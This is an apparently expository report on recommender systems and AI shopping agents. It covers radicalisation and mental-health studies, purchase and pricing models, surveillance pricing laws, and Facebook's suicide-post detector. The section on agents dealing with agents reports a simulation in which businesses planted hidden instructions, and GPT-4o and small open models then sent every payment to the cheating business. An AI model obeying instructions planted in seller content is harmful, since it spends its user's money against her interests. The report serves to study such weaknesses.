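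The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and they did detect that the opening video itself influenced moderates. This counts against the objection that nothing could have changed people's minds in 23 minutes. But a slant of three videos to one is mild, and the experiments compared slanted recommendations with balanced ones rather than with no recommendations.

The last experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the one before. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. Across all four experiments, Liu and colleagues found only minimal shifts in attitudes. They leave open the possibility that YouTube has radicalised some people. Their experiments could not measure the effect of months of viewing or of a harmful feed on a few susceptible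 people, and the researchers avoided topics such as white nationalism for ethical reasons.

### Test accounts and harmful spirals

Many fears about recommenders concern those few people. A teenager who lingers on sad videos, for example, might come to see little else. To test for this, auditors create accounts, make them behave in a set way and record what the platform recommends. Amnesty International did this on TikTok with accounts posing as teenagers interested in mental health. It reported that their feeds soon filled with videos about distress, some of which made suicide seem normal or romantic.

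A simple model shows how much depends on the script. Suppose that the share of sad videos in each batch equals the share of viewing time they received in the previous one. If an account watches sad videos $r$ times as long as other videos, and they start at a share of $s_0$, their share $s_k$ after $k$ batches satisfies

$$\frac{s_k}{1-s_k} = r^k\,\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

| | r | Start | After 1 batch | After 2 | After 3 |
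|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test account that watches sad videos for 30 seconds and others for 3** | 10 | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| **Person who watches sad videos for 15 seconds and others for 10** | 1.5 | 5% | 7% | 11% | 15% |

The person's feed is changing in the same way, but more slowly, and would reach 75 percent sad videos after ten batches if her viewing habits stayed the same. But if she tires of sad videos and watches them half as long as others for the next two batches, their share drops from 15 percent back to 4. She may also search for something else or close the app, neither of which the script allows.

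The disagreement between the two kinds of study is better documented for YouTube, though there it concerns political content. In work reviewed by Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and argued that the algorithm directs right-wing users to extreme content, although extremity increased only slightly from one video to the next. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their accounts the viewing histories of real people. When these accounts switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon lost their extremist slant. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes one of the researchers, Manoel Ribeiro, as saying that a person who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than usual.

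Real browsing records suggest that users' own choices matter too. In one large representative sample, people often reached YouTube videos through links on other websites. In another study, most viewers of extreme channels already subscribed to such channels. An account that only follows recommendations can't reproduce either habit. But the records don't show how the subscribers first found those channels, and a recommendation may have introduced them. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019, so results from different years may differ because the studies examined different systems.

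The audit of TikTok used scripted test accounts, so it shows what happens to someone who behaves like the script. A depressed teenager who watches every sad video to the end may behave very much like it. Donated viewing histories can show how common such people are, but only if they are willing to donate, and someone who is ashamed of what she watches may well not be.

An experiment's average effect is also a poor guide to this kind of harm. Suppose a feed raises distress by a full standard deviation in one user in a thousand and does nothing to the rest. The average effect is 0.001 standard deviations, and by the earlier formula a one-off survey would need about 16 million people in each group to detect it. Yet on a platform with 100 million users, the feed would harm 100,000 people. Researchers can do better by recruiting people who are already at risk, or by looking first for accounts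 whose feeds have narrowed sharply.

### Mood and mental health

A feed can change how people feel while they look at it. Participants in Piccardi's experiment reported less anger and sadness when the extension removed hostile posts, and the Twitter audit by Milli's team also linked engagement ranking to angrier readers. But when Piccardi's team asked about emotions over the whole week, the difference was no longer significant. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much longer study, and Gauthier and colleagues found none after seven weeks. Bad moods from a feed seem mostly to pass, at least in adults and on average.

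These results concern the order of the posts, not whether people would be better off without the app. Experiments that pay people to deactivate their accounts test that. One of them gives its main result in its title, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*. Someone who gives up Facebook loses the ranking, but also friends' photographs, news, comparisons with other people and a way to fill spare time, so the experiment can't show which of these lowered well-being.

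Researchers could separate the effect of ranking from that of the rest of the app by randomly assigning users to three groups. Suppose average life satisfaction is 6.3 out of 10 without the app, 6.1 with a chronological feed and 6.0 with a ranked one. Deactivating the ranked app would then raise average satisfaction by 0.3 points, of which only 0.1 would come from removing the ranking.

Even that 0.1 combines the effect of the posts with the effect of extra time on the app, because ranked feeds keep people there for longer, as the 2020 experiments showed. If the harm comes from lost sleep, a daily time limit might prevent it without any change to the ranking, but the limit would help less if the harm comes from the posts. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving half of each feed group the same limit.

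Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarisation, whereas replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed in 2020 did not. People who switch to a chronological feed still see the accounts that the algorithm led them to follow, while people who deactivate no longer do.

None of these experiments settles how feeds affect adolescents. The re-ranking studies and Meta's experiments enrolled only adults, and the average participant in the study of X's two feeds was about 50. A feed that doesn't change a 50-year-old's well-being could still affect a 14-year-old who uses it for different reasons.

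Observational studies link social media use to anxiety and depression, but as the deactivation study points out, this could reflect some other difference between heavy and light users. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, or a difficult home could cause both. Following the same teenagers over time helps establish which came first, but it does not remove the influence of factors the researchers did not measure.

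An experiment on teenagers' feeds would avoid that problem, but researchers could not ethically assign distressing videos to vulnerable children. They could instead use only the half of Piccardi's design that reduces exposure to posts. If the teenagers and their parents consented, researchers would demote videos about self-harm or extreme dieting for a randomly chosen half of the group, then compare them with the rest some months later. A browser extension would miss most of what teenagers see on their phones, so the study would probably need the platform's cooperation.

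## Predicting and automating purchases

A shop can measure its effects more easily than a social feed can because purchases leave a record, unlike changes in mood. Shops also let software do more, from suggesting a product or choosing an advertisement to setting a price for one customer or buying on her behalf.

| Step | What the system infers | What it does unasked | What a person still approves |
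|---|---|---|---|
| **Suggesting a product** | What the customer is likely to buy | Fills the space on the page | The customer approves the purchase |
| **Advertising** | How likely she is to click or buy | Picks the advertisement and its place | The advertiser approves the budget, the customer the purchase |
| **Setting an individual price** | How a price or discount would affect her decision | Shows her that price | The retailer approves the pricing rules, and the customer accepts a price without seeing what others pay |
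| **Buying for her** | What she means by her request | Searches, compares and sometimes pays | She approves the task, and in some designs the payment |

### Whether a recommendation causes the sale

A purchase-prediction model estimates how likely a customer is to buy a product soon, using data such as her earlier orders, her searches and the items left in her basket. Item-to-item filtering and JD's GenRec use such data to recommend products. But a customer who has a tent in her basket and has looked at a lantern twice will probably buy the lantern whether or not the shop recommends it. Counting the purchases that follow a recommendation therefore overstates its effect on sales. Better predictions make this problem worse because the shop recommends more products that customers would have bought anyway.

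To find out what recommendations add, the shop can hide them from a random holdout group. Suppose 5.0 percent of the shoppers who see recommendations buy something, compared with 4.2 percent of the holdout group:

$$\text{effect} = 5.0\% - 4.2\% = 0.8 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{share of purchases caused} = \frac{0.8}{5.0} = 16\%$$

The other 84 percent of purchases would have happened anyway. With 10,000 shoppers in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.2 to 1.4 points, too wide to be of much use. With 100,000 in each group, it narrows to between 0.6 and 1.0.

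The shop should compare the two groups' total spending, since a customer who buys the recommended lantern may have bought it instead of another one. It should also subtract returns, and it should run the test for weeks because some recommendations only lead customers to buy sooner what they would have bought anyway.

A holdout can also show whom to target. Suppose regular campers buy the lantern 60 percent of the time without a recommendation and 61 percent with one, while first-time campers buy it 5 percent of the time without a recommendation and 10 percent with one. A model that predicts purchases ranks regular campers first, although the recommendation raises their purchase rate by only one percentage point, compared with five for first-time campers.

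Without a holdout, researchers have to look for natural experiments. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used the browsing records of 2.1 million people who visited Amazon between September 2013 and May 2014. They looked for products whose traffic suddenly rose to at least five times its usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed fairly steady. Any extra clicks on those recommendations probably came from people who would not otherwise have looked for the recommended product.

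Suppose a page for gloves normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on a recommended hat. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visits produced 30 extra clicks, so the recommendation causes a click in 3 percent of visits. On a normal day it causes 3 of the 12 clicks, and the other 9 come from people who would have found the hat anyway. These numbers are invented, but they match the study's main estimates, a causal click rate of about 3 percent and a causal share of about a quarter.

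Roughly 30 percent of Amazon's product page views came from recommendations at the time, so the estimate implies that recommendations caused about 8 percent of views. That agrees with a randomised test cited by Sharma and colleagues, in which recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9 percent on a Latin American shopping site in 2012.

The Amazon study is a good reason not to equate clicks on recommendations with the effects of those recommendations, but its figures are old. It measured page views rather than purchases, and it covered only the "customers who bought this also bought" list, which was not personalised to the visitor. Popular products and e-books were also overrepresented. Newer company tests often measure something different. JD's live test of GenRec, for example, does not show how many sales JD would lose without any recommender.

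A click on a recommendation can help a customer even if she would have found the product anyway. Someone who would have searched for a hat, for example, finds it sooner, but a holdout test that counts only sales doesn't measure the time she saved.

### Choosing and placing advertisements

With an advertisement, the shop also has to consider what someone else will pay to reach the customer. A simple system that charges advertisers per click ranks the candidates by

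$$\text{expected revenue} = \text{bid} \times P(\text{click})$$

If a torch maker bids $1.00 per click and the customer has a 2 percent chance of clicking, the expected revenue is 2 cents. If a lantern maker bids 60 cents and the chance of a click is 5 percent, the expected revenue is 3 cents, so the lantern maker gets the ad space. The system makes this choice without human approval. The advertiser approves the advertisement and a budget, and can also let software set the individual bids.

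Bidding software that gets credit for every purchase after an advertisement will learn to pay to reach people who were already about to buy. Suppose it costs $100 to advertise to 1,000 shoppers, and the purchase rates are the same as in the holdout example. The advertiser sees 50 purchases and concludes that each cost $2. But the advertising caused only eight of them, so each extra sale cost $12.50.

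Advertising can also appear in a conversation with a shopping assistant, where it may be harder to recognise. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose an e-book using a search page or an AI assistant, and some of the assistants had instructions to persuade. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favoured. A shop could ask its customers the same questions and compare their answers with the list of products it was paid to promote.

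### Private facts in a shopping basket

Ordinary purchases can together reveal something that none of them would reveal alone. Suppose 2 percent of a shop's customers are pregnant, and pregnant customers are six times as likely as others to buy each of three common products. If the purchases are otherwise unrelated, each one multiplies the odds of pregnancy by six:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 6$$

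| Products bought | Chance that the customer is pregnant |
|---|---|
| **None of the three considered yet** | 2% |
| **One** | 11% |
| **Two** | 42% |
| **All three** | 82% |

A shop that sent baby coupons to everyone who bought all three items would expose a private fact about most of them and be wrong about nearly one in five.

In the best-known case, coupons from the US retailer Target supposedly revealed a teenager's pregnancy to her father. The story comes from a 2012 magazine article by the journalist Charles Duhigg. Duhigg named a Target statistician who had built a pregnancy-prediction model, so the model is fairly well documented. His source for the story about the angry father was an unnamed employee who had taken part in the conversation with the father. That account does not establish that the model, rather than a routine mailing, selected the daughter for the coupons.

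The evidence that retailers keep such profiles is firmer. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, found that the supermarket chain Kroger inferred its shoppers' income, family size, education and gender. One shopper who used a state privacy law to request her data received 62 pages.

### Setting a price for one person

These inferences can also affect what a customer pays. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, published initial findings on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices. They examined documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that advise retailers or supply them with pricing tools. The companies had at least 250 clients in total, and their tools could use a person's location, browsing, abandoned baskets and mouse movements.

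The FTC's examples are hypothetical, because the agency is not allowed to reveal the companies' trade secrets. In one, a system identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on her first page of results. That would raise what she spends without changing the price of any product. The findings show what retailers can do, but not how often they do it or how much it costs shoppers. The commissioners voted 3–2 to release the findings.

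To see why a retailer would want individual prices, suppose a box of cereal costs the shop $3.00, and the shop tests two prices on comparable groups of shoppers.

| Shoppers | Buyers at $4.00 | Buyers at $4.40 | Profit at $4.00 | Profit at $4.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No other store nearby** | 60 | 58 | $60.00 | $81.20 |
| **Another store nearby** | 40 | 22 | $40.00 | $30.80 |
| **Everyone** | 100 | 80 | $100.00 | $112.00 |

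If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it will choose $4.40. If it can charge the two groups different prices, it will still charge $4.40 to people with no other store nearby but $4.00 to the rest, for a profit of $121.20.

Whether this helps customers depends on the price they would otherwise have paid. If everyone would have paid $4.40, some people save 40 cents and 18 more of them buy the cereal. But if everyone would have paid $4.00, nobody gains, and the people with the least choice pay more. The law firm Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* argues that a personal coupon can lead to a purchase that benefits both buyer and seller, but it gives only an example and no data on how often this happens.

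### The Instacart tests

The grocery delivery company Instacart bought the pricing software Eversight in 2022. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the US advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, reports that Instacart also advertises offers that retailers and brands can target by criteria such as how close a customer is to a competing store. Groundwork investigated Instacart's prices with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union.

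In September 2025, volunteers filled identical baskets from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 sent in usable data. About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent, and at most 23 percent, above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Washington store had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79.

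The researchers then checked whether shoppers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart explained the differences. The effects were small and not statistically significant. This fits Instacart's defence, summarised in PPC Land's *Instacart hit with $60 million fine for hidden fees and subscription traps*, that retailers set the prices and that the tests were random and used no personal data. The sample was too small and unusual to rule out every kind of targeting, but the investigation is evidence of hidden price tests rather than of surveillance pricing.

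Groundwork's most quoted figure is $1,200 a year for a family of four, which the group calculated from a variation of about 7 percent in basket totals. A family would lose that much only if it always got high prices and would otherwise always have got low ones. In random price tests, it would pay more on some items and less on others.

Random tests can still lead to higher prices, because they show the retailer how much it can charge. Instacart advertised that Eversight could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 percent and its profit per additional sale by 2 to 5 percent. The company also wrote that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment."

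Instacart told CBS News in December 2025 that it was ending all item price tests immediately (*Instacart to end AI price tests for retailers following investigation*). According to Consumer Reports, retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts on Instacart's customers. In the cereal example, giving some shoppers a 40-cent coupon on a $4.40 list price has the same effect as charging two prices.

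### Laws on personal prices

US lawmakers introduced over 100 bills on data-driven pricing in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026). The laws passed so far either require a notice or ban certain prices.

Since 2025, New York has required businesses that use personal data to set prices by algorithm to display a notice. PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* gives the wording: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Businesses that omit it face penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Industry groups argued that the requirement violated their freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case, MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* reports. Shoppers cannot tell from the notice whether they are paying more or less than other people. Connecticut's rule is more informative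 because retailers there must label prices that they have raised using personal data.

A Maryland law that took effect on 1 October 2026 prohibits certain food retailers and delivery services from using personal data or dynamic pricing to charge a particular consumer more, according to Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation* (2026). Consumer Reports objects that the law sets no standard price. A shop could list a cereal at $5.00 and give every shopper a discount, charging some $4.40 and others $4.00. The law also exempts loyalty schemes and does not cover prices aimed at narrow groups rather than individuals. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and must first give a company 45 days to correct the violation.

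New Jersey avoids the problem of the standard price by banning any grocery price that varies with personal data. Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing* reports that the law takes effect on 1 August 2027 and defines groceries to include household and beauty products. It is the first such state law to let shoppers sue.

New York's legislature passed a wider ban in June 2026. The governor has until the end of the year to act on it, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). New York City's council approved its own ban on 12 November. The city's ban allows genuine discounts and loyalty programmes, and Seattle had adopted a similar one a month earlier (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026).

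Laws that cover only the use of personal data may not apply to random price tests. New Jersey's ban would probably not have stopped Instacart's tests, if the company described them accurately.

### What shopping agents choose

A shopping agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that searches for products and can buy them for its user. In September 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which lets users buy products inside ChatGPT. An agent that pays without asking gives the customer no chance to reject a poor suggestion, so the way it tends to choose products matters more.

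Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to study those habits. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a typical person. In 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, tags, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then estimated how much each change added to a product's appeal. If a change adds $\beta$, a product that the agent previously chose with probability $p$ has a new probability of

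$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta}}$$

The shop's "Overall Pick" tag had a $\beta$ of 1.06 for Claude Sonnet 4, enough to raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to 24.3 percent. The table shows how three changes affect a product that starts at 10 percent.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Sponsored" tag** | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
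| **"Overall Pick" tag** | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| **Rating higher by 0.1 stars** | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents gave little weight to paid placement but great weight to the shop's endorsement, which lets the shop influence them. Their choices also depended on a product's position on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner, while GPT-4.1 favored the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

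The agents also made simple mistakes. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. Newer models made fewer such errors, and errors were less common when the price difference was larger.

Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, also found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially shifted agents' choices.

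### Agents that deal with other agents

In Allouah's shop, the products could not answer questions. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation from Microsoft, put agents on both sides. Customer agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked them questions and paid for an offer, while other agents replied for the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers scored each purchase as

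$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $V$ is what the customer's request is worth to her, $P$ is the price, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set $V$ at twice the average price. If a meal averages $20, then $V$ is $40, and a suitable meal at $24 scores 16. One at $18 scores 22. A $24 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating she asked for scores −24.

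The agents' most serious flaw was their tendency to take the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first of three offers 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that responding first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from offering a better or cheaper meal.

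The total score also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three: by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to do minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

Some businesses in the simulation cheated with fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to choose them. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business.

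The two studies found different effects of position. In Bansal's simulation, the leading models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list. The difference may be because those agents could ask questions before deciding, whereas Allouah's had to choose at once from eight differing products. An operator should therefore test an agent in the kind of shop where it will work, and repeat the test after every update. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

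All these results come from 2025 models and artificial shops. The agents received either an exact list of requirements or almost no information about the buyer. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) studies a more natural case, in which the agent gets a description of the buyer in words, without numerical limits.

### Whether a shop can keep agents out

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over who decides whether an AI agent may use an online store. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can browse and buy on Amazon through a user's own account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise this, and Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it.

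Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian computer fraud laws. It argued that Perplexity's assistant, Comet, broke Amazon's terms of service, put customers' privacy at risk and forced Amazon to filter out false ad views before billing advertisers. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being, reasoning that the assistant needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given permission, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

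On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order, and the case returned to the lower court. The Ninth Circuit held that a customer who gives the assistant a task is the one accessing Amazon's computers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. The ruling applies only to the facts presented so far and sets no general rule for agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. Comet's assistant depends on a user's direction, so a court might take a different view of an agent that restocks a kitchen for months on one instruction.

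### What customers gain

Supporters expect shopping agents to save time and compare more products than a person would. Bansal's simulation gives this some support. When the search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Even with an ordinary search, the better models outperformed a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without checking its other features. A 2025 study cited in *When Agents Shop for You* found that assistants deployed by sellers increased sales and reduced returns. The drop in returns, unlike the rise in sales, suggests that customers got more suitable products.

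None of this compares agents with real customers shopping for themselves. Researchers could give people the same shopping list and budget, randomly assign half of them an agent, and compare prices, time spent and returns. A month later, they could ask both groups whether they would buy the same things again.

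## Building a detector for suicidal posts

A social platform can't check its predictions about despairing posts the way a shop checks its predictions against purchases, because the platform's logs don't record whether the writer was in danger. People therefore have to read and judge example posts before a program can learn from them. Facebook's system is the best documented of this kind. The company published its technical account in February 2018 and added a warning in 2021 that the information may be outdated, so the account describes the detector's early history rather than its present form.

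### Learning from posts that reviewers had cleared

Facebook originally relied on friends and relatives to report worrying posts, but reports often came too late or not at all. To find more of these posts, engineers first tried searching for keywords from experts, but this also picked out jokes like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself".

The engineers then used reviewers' past decisions on reported posts as labels. Posts that reviewers had judged serious became the positive examples. Card, a product director at the company, says the team's breakthrough was realising that it could use posts that users had reported and reviewers had cleared as negative examples. Hardly any of the other posts on Facebook resemble a suicidal post, so they were less useful for this purpose.

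Some invented percentages show why this helped:

| Phrase | Suicidal posts containing it | All other posts | Reported posts that reviewers cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"kill myself"** | 30% | 0.01% | 25% |
| **"homework"** | 1% | 1% | 10% |

The phrase "kill myself" is 3,000 times as common in suicidal posts as in all other posts, so it looks like near proof of danger, while "homework" is no help in telling the two groups apart. But "kill myself" is only 1.2 times as common in suicidal posts as in the cleared posts, and "homework" is ten times as common in the cleared posts as in the suicidal ones. A program trained on the cleared posts therefore has to use the words around "kill myself" as well as the phrase itself.

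Only posts that someone reported have these labels. If a man's friends don't recognise his way of writing as a warning, posts like his will be missing from the examples, just as a recommender's log has no clicks on items it never showed. The labels also record a reviewer's judgement of the post, not what happened to the writer afterwards.

### Scoring the post and its comments

The first text classifier cut each post into chunks of different lengths. A chunk got a positive weight if it was much more common in the suicidal examples, and a negative weight if it was much more common in the others. Suppose "kill myself" has a weight of +2 and "so much homework" a weight of −3. The homework joke contains both, so it scores −1, while "I want to kill myself" on its own scores +2.

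A separate classifier scored the comments. Friends know how the writer usually talks, whether he has just lost his job and whether he is answering his phone. The program lacks this information, but it can analyze how friends react, and hardly anyone responds to a joke about homework with "Tell me where you are". Comments also help separate urgent cases from less urgent ones. When reviewers had found someone in imminent danger, friends had tended to write comments like "Has anyone heard from him/her?", whereas less urgent posts drew comments like "Call anytime".

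Facebook later trained another classifier on individual comments, taken from posts that reviewers had escalated for possible in-person help. Because the number of comments varies between posts, the engineers summarised each post's comment scores by their maximum, mean and three percentiles. If a worried friend's comment scores 0.9 and 19 others score 0.1, the mean is only 0.14, but the maximum is still 0.9.

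Comments are a weak signal because they take time to arrive, and an isolated person who posts at four in the morning may get none. When comments do arrive, someone has already noticed, but the software can still help. A friend who writes "Tell me where you are" doesn't know where the person is, and Facebook may be able to work it out.

A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, combined the text scores with the number of reactions, the hour, the day of the week and whether the post was on the writer's own timeline or a friend's. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the comment score is above 0.7 and, if so, whether the post appeared before dawn. Experts had told the company that the early morning and Sundays, with the working week ahead, were common times for people to think about suicide. In the best-performing version, text accounted for 80 percent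 of the inputs' total importance.

Facebook later added DeepText, a neural network that gives words with similar meanings similar embeddings. Combining it with the older chunk-counting model worked better than using either alone. Engineers were also starting to use DeepText to match words across languages, so that posts from a language with many labelled examples could improve detection in a language with few. In 2018 the detector covered English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, according to *Here's why Facebook's suicide-screening tool is used in the US* in Becker's Hospital Review.

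### From a high score to a phone call

A reviewer could dismiss a high-scoring post or show its writer a helpline number and a prompt to contact a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, Facebook could call the emergency services, which in the US usually meant a local 911 centre.

Software ordered the queue of cases for reviewers. Facebook reported in 2017 that the cases the software marked as most urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. For live videos, it showed reviewers when comments, reactions and reports had surged. Once staff had decided to call, software combined information about the person's location to help find the right emergency team, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*.

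On its current help page, Meta still mentions worrying phrases and concerned comments as signals. The detector now covers posts and live video on both Facebook and Instagram. The page has no technical details about the current model.

### What the published counts include

The company has released four figures that look like points on one curve but do not all count the same thing.

| Published | Figure | What it counts |
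|---|---|---|
| **November 2017** | Over 100 in one month | Wellness checks that began with a machine detection |
| **September 2018** | Over 1,000 since the launch in 2017 | Wellness checks that began with a machine detection |
| **November 2018** | 3,500 in one year | Reports to emergency services that began with a machine detection |
| **July 2026** | Over 19,000 in the previous year | Referrals to emergency services for any post that Meta became aware of |

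The two figures from late 2018 are hard to reconcile. If both were exact and counted the same thing, Facebook would have made about 2,500 of the 3,500 reports in roughly two months. That is about 40 a day, compared with an average of about 10 a day for the year. More likely, "over 1,000" was imprecise or out of date, or the company had changed what it counted.

The 19,000 referrals average about 52 a day across Facebook and Instagram. The closest available breakdown between software and user reports is several years old. Mosseri (2020), the head of Instagram, wrote in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that software had found more than 80 percent of the accounts the company escalated in the US between August and October 2020. If the same share applied worldwide today, software would have flagged about 15,000 of the 19,000 referrals first. But the older figure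 also includes accounts the company referred to local support organisations, and the share may have changed. None of the four counts shows how many of the people were in danger.

### Why the EU is different

Facebook began extending the detector beyond the US in November 2017 but left out the EU. In VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe*, the lawyer Ashley Winton said that a company would need a person's explicit consent to infer that they had depression or another medical condition. A program that scans everyone's posts would therefore need consent from every user. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, did not remove the problem.

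Facebook says its software looks for a type of content and does not diagnose anyone. This fairly describes how the classifier works, but its output still marks a named person as possibly suicidal, which a regulator could reasonably regard as health information.

The EU got part of the system in November 2020. Software could make likely suicide and self-harm content there less visible, for instance by keeping it out of recommendations, and could delete posts that it classified with very high confidence as breaking the rules. It could not send posts to human reviewers, a limit that Instagram attributed to privacy considerations under the GDPR, according to The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content*. The EU version therefore lacked the steps that could bring help, though friends could still report a post, as users can everywhere.

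The UK was under the same restriction until April 2022, when Instagram announced that the software had started sending UK posts to reviewers. This followed talks with the health department and the data protection regulator. The UK had kept the GDPR's rules largely unchanged after leaving the EU, so whether posts can be sent to reviewers seems to depend partly on how regulators interpret the rules.

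In the same announcement, Mosseri confirmed that the EU was still excluded, and it probably still is. Meta's help page says the technology is used to get help to people "in many countries", but doesn't list them. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* quotes Meta as telling EU regulators that legal restrictions prevent it from using its classifiers to look for suicidal content in Facebook groups. Neither statement proves that ordinary posts in the EU are still excluded, but both are consistent with it.

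### Alerts from searches and private chats

A detector that reads posts can find only people who post. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died in 2025 at 29. She had hidden her suicidal thoughts from her family, her best friend and her therapist, but had discussed her struggles with ChatGPT for months. A detector that reads private chats lacks friends' comments, which were one of the most informative signals Facebook had. But it has far more of the person's own words to work with, as Rottenberg's conversation ran to nearly 1,800 pages.

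In 2026, Meta and OpenAI extended detection to searches and chats. Their new features differ in whom they alert and who makes the decision.

| Feature | Who is told | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts about teenagers' searches on Instagram and Facebook** | A parent who uses Meta's supervision tools | Software, using a threshold that Meta chose |
| **Alerts about teenagers' chats with Meta AI** | A parent who uses the supervision tools | Meta's staff, after software flags the chat |
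| **Planned referrals from chats with Meta AI** | Emergency services | Not specified when Meta announced the plan |
| **Trusted Contact in ChatGPT** | An adult whom the user has chosen | OpenAI's reviewers, after software flags the chat |

Instagram already blocked searches for terms clearly linked to suicide or self-harm and showed helplines instead. In early 2026 it also began notifying a supervising parent when a teenager tries several such searches within a short time. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) lists the kinds of search that count towards an alert, from phrases promoting self-harm to the word "suicide". The company has not published exactly how many searches trigger one. It admits that some alerts will be unnecessary and that too many of those would make the alerts less useful.

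Meta first offered the alerts in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, then extended them to the EU, Brazil and India in May and to the rest of the world in August. They apply only to families enrolled in supervision, and Meta told parents and teenagers about them in advance. Enrolment may give the company something closer to consent than it has when it scans everyone's posts.

As Meta describes it, this is a rule about search terms, similar to the keyword list that failed for posts. People are less likely to joke in a search box, but a pupil researching an essay on suicide prevention could still set off an alert. The parent would see that the teenager had repeatedly searched for such terms, but not the searches themselves.

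Meta built a separate detection system for chats with its assistant, Meta AI, with advice from parents and experts. It looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones. Meta instructs reviewers to alert the parent if they can't tell what the teenager meant, so their review removes clear mistakes but not doubtful cases. On 29 October, Meta extended the search alerts to Facebook and the chat alerts to Facebook and Messenger, and its staff were still checking flagged chats before any alert went out, according to RTV Slon's *Meta širi upozorenja roditeljima na Facebook i Messenger*. Parents don't see what their children wrote in these chats either, according to Engadget's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*.

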